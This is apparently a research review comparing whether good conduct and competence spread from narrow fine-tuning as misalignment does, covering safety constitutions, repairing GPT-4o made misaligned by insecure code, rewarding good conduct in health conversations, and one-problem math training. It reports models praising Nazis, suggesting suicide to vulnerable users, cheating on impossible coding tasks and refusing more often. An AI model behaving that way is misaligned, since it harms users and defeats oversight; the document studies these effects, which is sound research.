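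Across the three experiments, the outcome affected perceived morality by 0.35 standardized units, and good or bad intentions affected perceived competence by 0.25. This conflicts with the asymmetry in the 2026 experiments, although the uncertainty ranges of the two figures overlap. Stasiuk and colleagues suggest that a success or a mistake affects people's whole impression of an expert, or that people see doing one's job well as a moral duty in itself.

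An AI assistant is much closer to a mechanic or a physician than to someone learning to swim, because people come to it with problems they can't solve themselves. If models have learned to hold experts' mistakes against their character, even carefully chosen honest mistakes might make the assistant's character seem slightly worse. A researcher could test this by training one model on a student's mistakes and another on the same mistakes made by a professional adviser, then comparing how the models behave when they play neither role.

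## Whether good work and good conduct spread from narrow training

Emergent alignment means that fine-tuning a model on good conduct in one narrow subject improves its conduct across many subjects. Training GPT-4o on secure code couldn't show whether this happens, because the model already behaved well. A test needs a model whose conduct has room to improve.

### Refusals that spread beyond harassment

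Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, started by fine-tuning Mistral 7B, a small open model, to follow instructions, without any safety training. This "helpful-only" model had much room to improve. It gave harmful replies to 92.1% of 240 requests from HarmBench, a test set covering topics such as hacking, weapons and propaganda.

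They then trained it on 1,000 more examples. Half were ordinary helpful replies, and half were safe replies to requests from a single category, either harassment or illegal acts. To produce each safe reply, they had a much larger model criticize and rewrite the helpful-only model's answer over three rounds, following a "constitution" of ten principles. They used four constitutions. One was based on the consequences of acts, one on moral duties and one on the virtues of the agent, while the last required the model to serve humans and let them choose its goals. For comparison, they also trained models on safe replies from many categories.

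The table shows the percentage of each model's replies that were harmful. The third and fifth columns of figures cover only a category that the researchers kept out of the narrow training examples.

| Constitution | Broad training, all requests | Harassment only, all requests | Harassment only, chemical and biological requests | Illegal acts only, all requests | Illegal acts only, misinformation requests |
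|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 92.1 | 92.1 | 97.6 | 92.1 | 90.7 |
| Consequences | 7.8 | 18.5 | 31.9 | 13.3 | 24.4 |
| Duties | 6.3 | 22.8 | 36.7 | 10.2 | 15.2 |
| Virtues | 4.4 | 22.0 | 44.3 | 9.5 | 13.3 |
| Subordinate to humans | 15.8 | 35.8 | 44.3 | 19.4 | 28.9 |

Training on harassment alone achieved 74% to 87% of the reduction that broad training did, depending on the constitution. Training on illegal acts alone achieved at least 93%, but that subject is broad, since hacking and making chemical weapons are also illegal. On chemical and biological requests, three of the four models trained only on illegal acts did slightly better than their broadly trained counterparts.

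Harassment is the better test, and the effect there was weaker on topics further from the training examples. Li, Dai and colleagues found the same pattern after harmful training, where misalignment faded as test prompts became less like the training examples. A study comparing good and bad training would therefore have to test each on topics equally far from its training.

The good conduct that spread in these models was mostly refusal. A model could learn to turn down requests that sound harmful, whatever the topic, without improving in any other way. The 500 helpful replies discouraged the models from refusing everything, but we can't tell from the harm rate alone whether they also refuse innocent questions that sound dangerous.

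A second test suggests that the models learned more than refusal. Del Pinal and colleagues gave the models 360 statements about ethics and asked whether each was something they would say. After harassment training under the consequences constitution, agreement with utilitarian statements rose from 61% to 84%, and agreement with duty-based ones fell from 63% to 32%. Under the duties constitution, agreement rose to 96% for duty-based statements and fell to 35% for utilitarian ones. However, the refusals included reasons written in the vocabulary of the theory. For example, a refusal to help ruin a coworker's reputation included the claim that each person has "inviolable dignity". The models may therefore have learned to talk like a Kantian or a utilitarian without learning to behave better.

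### Bioethics and fishing quotas

*Some Generalizations of Emergent Misalignment* describes a student experiment from a Harvard course on AI safety. The students trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a very small model, on 6,000 bioethics questions with answers that GPT-4o had written following four standard principles of medical ethics. They then asked the model 50 questions about environmental policy and had GPT-4o score the answers out of 100 for alignment and coherence. The average alignment score rose from 77.6 to 82.4, and the coherence score rose from 81.8 to 84.9. An earlier attempt with about 600 examples had failed.

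It isn't clear that the model's conduct improved. One question was whether to enforce fishing quotas even if communities lose their livelihoods. The original model listed pros and cons without answering, and counted the long-term sustainability of fish stocks on both sides. The trained model gave a shorter reply that took a position, which is better mainly because it is clearer. GPT-4o is a much more capable writer than the model it was teaching, so some of what spread from bioethics to fishing may have been competence.

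The students' second experiment strengthens that suspicion. They took 6,000 everyday requests, such as how to use an author's quotes in a research paper, and trained the same model on its own answers. Its alignment score on general questions rose from 76.6 to 87.9, and its coherence from 86.7 to 92.3. When they used answers from stronger models instead, alignment rose only to 79.9, which is not a reliable difference, and coherence fell to 75.4. The two experiments used different test questions, so the sizes of their gains aren't directly comparable. Still, training that included no ethics evidently raised the model's alignment score by more than ten points.

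### Repairing a misaligned model

Good examples seem to have the most effect when a model has only recently become misaligned. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI took the version of GPT-4o that they had trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code and trained it for 35 more steps, with four good examples in each. Afterward, 0.1% of its answers were misaligned (a single ambiguous case) when the good examples were secure code, and 0.5% when they were correct health advice.

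The repair was less complete than it looks from these figures. When a wider range of bad behaviors was tested, some had not returned to their original level after 180 steps. The model repaired with health advice also still wrote insecure code more often than the one repaired with secure code. Good advice on another subject seems to have removed the general misbehavior but left more of the insecure coding than training on secure code did.

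About 140 good examples reversed the effect of 6,000 bad ones, but they only had to restore good conduct that GPT-4o had already learned and had shown until shortly before. The difference in numbers is therefore weak evidence that good conduct spreads more easily than bad. Misalignment may also be a superficial part of what the bad examples taught. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, found that it appears late in training, after the model has nearly mastered the narrow task, and that developers can often avoid it by stopping training earlier.

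It's also uncertain whether the examples had to be good. In *Reproduction, Extension & Mitigations*, Tennant, Timm and colleagues first made a Llama model misaligned with 2,752 pieces of dangerous medical advice. They then trained it on questions and answers based on essays that were optimistic about AI, and its misalignment fell to roughly where it had been before the medical advice. One reader objected that ordinary text unrelated to AI might have worked just as well by making the model forget the bad advice, and the experiment had no control to test this. Such a control is also needed because Rao and colleagues found that most of the apparent recovery in their own models came from changes in reply length.

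Harmless text doesn't always help, however. Wang and colleagues also studied a helpful-only version of GPT-4o that sometimes suggested suicide to vulnerable users. Fine-tuning it on benign data written by people made this behavior worse.

### Rewarding good conduct in health conversations

The closest counterpart to emergent misalignment comes from another OpenAI study, *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning with health conversations in which they rewarded good conduct. They gave a second model the same amount of training without the replacement.

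The model trained on the health conversations scored higher on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health, and its average gain across all 19 was 11.3 percentage points. Fourteen of the improvements were reliable, and one test showed a reliable decline. The model scored 66.3 for honesty in its written reasoning, compared with 59.5. On impossible programming tasks, which create an incentive to cheat, it scored 40.0 for avoiding cheating, compared with 13.6. Its gain of 3.7 points on a general test of misalignment was not reliable.

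The researchers ran several checks on a related model, whose 5% covered twelve subjects instead of one. In one check, they kept the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead of good conduct. This produced no reliable improvement on any of ten tests, while rewarding good conduct improved results on seven, so the topics of the conversations can't explain the improvement. The model rewarded for good conduct also refused more often, with refusals rising from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment tests and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday chats. But when the researchers compared only requests that neither model had refused, it still did better on 19 of 20 tests.

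This is good evidence that good conduct can spread from one subject to others. But the training was narrow only in its subject. It rewarded general traits such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, and many of the tests measured the same traits in other settings. Writing insecure code, by contrast, is one specific kind of misdeed, and models trained to do it also praised Nazis. The equivalent for good conduct would be a model that learned only to warn beginners about security holes and then became more honest about medicine.

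The twelve-subject model also became more capable. It scored 76.2% on graduate-level science questions, compared with 71.5% for the model with the usual training, and 30.5% on a software engineering test, compared with 23.4%. People similarly infer ability from character, but the model may simply have practiced skills that the tests require. Science and engineering were among the twelve subjects, and its training rewarded habits such as recognizing uncertainty and planning for what could go wrong.

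### No exact mirror of the harmful case

None of these experiments reverses the insecure-code experiment, which started with a well-behaved assistant and made it worse. Del Pinal and colleagues started with a model that had never had safety training. Wang and colleagues repaired a model that had been well behaved a few thousand training examples earlier. Jagadeesh and colleagues mixed their good examples into a much larger training program.

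The large reductions Del Pinal and colleagues found match Evans's prediction for ethical training of a misaligned model. They don't show that good examples would change a model more than bad ones would if the model had equal room to improve or worsen.

Model size complicates the comparison too. Schreiber and Goldstein found consistent emergent misalignment in GPT-4o but in only two of 12 open models, and larger models were more susceptible. But Paulo and colleagues found it in every open model they tried. If Schreiber and Goldstein are right about size, comparing Mistral 7B trained on good examples with GPT-4o trained on bad ones would confuse the effect of the examples with that of size.

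Domingues and colleagues control for more of these differences. Their benchmark pairs every harmful training set with a matched benign one and measures how far each model moves from its starting point. But the benign sets serve as controls, so they only have to be harmless. A test of emergent alignment would need training examples that show better conduct than the starting model's own.

The most direct approach would be to start with a model that behaves well about half the time, then train one copy on good replies and another on bad replies to the same requests. Jagadeesh and colleagues' method would suit this because researchers could keep the same health conversations and reverse the reward.

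### One mathematics problem

Training on a narrow task can improve a model's work on a wide range of problems, at least within mathematics. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a small mathematical model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, on a single problem about the pressure of wind on a sail. The model tried the problem repeatedly and earned a reward whenever its final answer was 12.8. Its score on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 36.0% to about 74%. Training on 1,209 different problems did no better than training on the best single problem.

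The model improved in every area of mathematics tested. After training on one geometry problem, it solved 89.5% of the algebra problems, up from 37.1%, and 83.9% of the number theory problems, up from 24.2%. Training on a problem from one area didn't always help that area most. One number theory problem raised the number theory score to 66.1%, while a precalculus problem raised it to 82.3%.

The effect was much smaller outside mathematics. Training on the geometry problem raised the score on school science questions from 48.0% to 55.8% for the easier set and from 30.2% to 33.4% for the harder one. Training on all 1,209 problems lowered the score on the easier set to 42.2%.

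A problem about a sail can't teach number theory, so nearly all of this must be ability the model already had. It also already had most of what it needed for the sail problem. Before any training, 57.8% of its attempts gave 12.7 as the answer, which is closer to the exact answer than the 12.8 that earned the reward.

Much of the gain seems to come from a change of style. The original model often failed to finish its answers properly. On one test problem, it copied the question, repeated the word "Highlight" and never gave an answer. When Wang, Yang and colleagues replaced the reward for correct answers with a bonus for more varied output, the MATH500 score still rose to 63.4%. They acknowledge that, for some training problems, most of the improvement may come from fixing the format of the answers.

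The rest looks like better use of existing ability. Before the hundredth step of training, the model was already answering the sail problem correctly almost every time, but its average score on six mathematics tests rose another 3.4 points over the next 1,440 steps. Late in training, it also used words such as "recheck" and "recalculate" more often on the tests.

Results from other models support this reading. The version of the same model that its developers had already trained as an assistant rose only from 73.4% to 74.6%. Training on the sail problem therefore brought the version without assistant training to roughly the score that ordinary assistant training had produced. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct had more room to improve but rose only from 40.8% to 45.8%. A low starting score isn't enough for a large gain, presumably because the model must also have unused ability.

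This spread differs from what the ability reversal would predict. When people judge ability, a success counts for more if the task is hard, but the sail problem was easy for the model. The smallest gain of those tested, 9 points, came from a problem so hard that the model almost never earned the reward, and a model learns little from this kind of training when it rarely succeeds.

Poor work on the training problem didn't spread to the test problems either. After about 1,400 steps, the model's reasoning about the sail began to turn into gibberish in several languages, with the correct calculation mixed in. Its answers to the test problems stayed readable and about as accurate as before.

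### Rewarding the wrong answer

No published study appears to have trained matched models on competent and incompetent examples and compared how far the effects spread. The closest comparison is a small part of Wang, Yang and colleagues' experiment, in which they kept the sail problem and changed only the answer that earned the reward. The table shows each model's best percentage on MATH500 and on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME competition, which are harder.

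| Rewarded answer | MATH500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 36.0 | 6.7 |
| 12.8, the listed answer | 74.8 | 17.5 |
| 12.7, slightly more accurate | 73.4 | 17.9 |
| 4, a wrong answer | 57.0 | 9.2 |
| 929725, an absurd answer | 64.4 | 9.6 |

The model learned to answer 4, and its score on MATH500 still rose by 21 points. Training on a mistake can therefore improve a model's work, because the model also learns other behavior that the training reinforces, such as completing its answers.

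The run with the absurd answer is a fairer baseline than the starting model. The model didn't learn to give that answer, so it could get the side benefits of training without any consistent reward for being right or wrong. Compared with that run, rewarding the right answer added 10.4 points on MATH500 and rewarding the wrong one subtracted 7.4. On the AIME problems, the gain was 7.9 points and the loss was 0.4.

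These differences are weak evidence for the ability reversal. They come from one small model and one problem, and all the tests were mathematical. The researchers reported the best score each model reached at any stage of training, which tends to hide damage. A model can also reach 4 through sound reasoning with a slip at the end, so rewarding that answer may have taught it little about reasoning badly. They also didn't test whether the model became less honest, which would be worth knowing because training on invalid solutions to math problems made other models more inclined toward evil.

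### Percentage points and log-odds

Even a matched comparison could mislead if it measured spread in percentage points. Suppose a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly, and a researcher trains one copy on good chess and another on bad chess. The first copy's score on law rises to 95%, and the second's falls to 81%. Because the rise is 5 points and the fall is 9, bad play would appear to spread almost twice as far as good play.

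But the first copy had only 10 points left to gain. A common way to allow for this is to convert each score to log-odds,

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p)),

where p is the proportion correct and ln is the natural logarithm. At 90%, the odds of a correct answer are 9 to 1. At 95% they are 19 to 1, which is 2.11 times as high. Dividing the original odds by 2.11 instead gives 4.26 to 1, or 81%. The rise and the fall are therefore both changes of 0.75 in log-odds, and good and bad play spread equally far. The bell-curve scale that Mukherjee and colleagues used gives almost the same answer, with 82% in place of 81%.

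Percentage points exaggerate how far failure spreads when a model starts with high scores, and how far success spreads when it starts with low ones. For example, from 10%, equal changes in log-odds raise a score to 19% or lower it to about 5%.

How large some of the published gains look depends on the scale. In Jagadeesh and colleagues' study, the health conversations raised the score for avoiding cheating by 26.4 points, from 13.6 to 40.0, but raised the score on a set of alignment questions by only 4.3 points, from 94.0 to 98.3. If we treat the scores as proportions, the gains in log-odds are nearly the same, at 1.44 and 1.31.

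Log-odds can also show when a small gain isn't due to a lack of room for improvement. On MATH500, the assistant version of Qwen's mathematical model gained 1.2 points from the sail problem, while the untrained version gained about 38. In log-odds, the gains are 0.06 and about 1.6. The assistant version started at 73%, which left it plenty of room, so it really did learn less.

But the conversion to log-odds fails when a score is 0% or 100%, and the best-known results on emergent misalignment start from 0%. GPT-4o went from 0% misaligned answers to about 20% on the chosen questions. If its true starting rate was 1%, that is a change of 3.2 in log-odds. If it was 0.1%, the change is 5.5. In Del Pinal and colleagues' study, harassment training under the duties constitution raised the rate of safe replies from 7.9% to 77.2%, a change of 3.7. Even if the two studies had used the same model and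 questions, no one could say which kind of training had the broader effect without knowing how rarely the original GPT-4o misbehaved. Questions that the original model gets right about half the time would avoid the problem, because equal changes in log-odds from 50% are also equal in percentage points.
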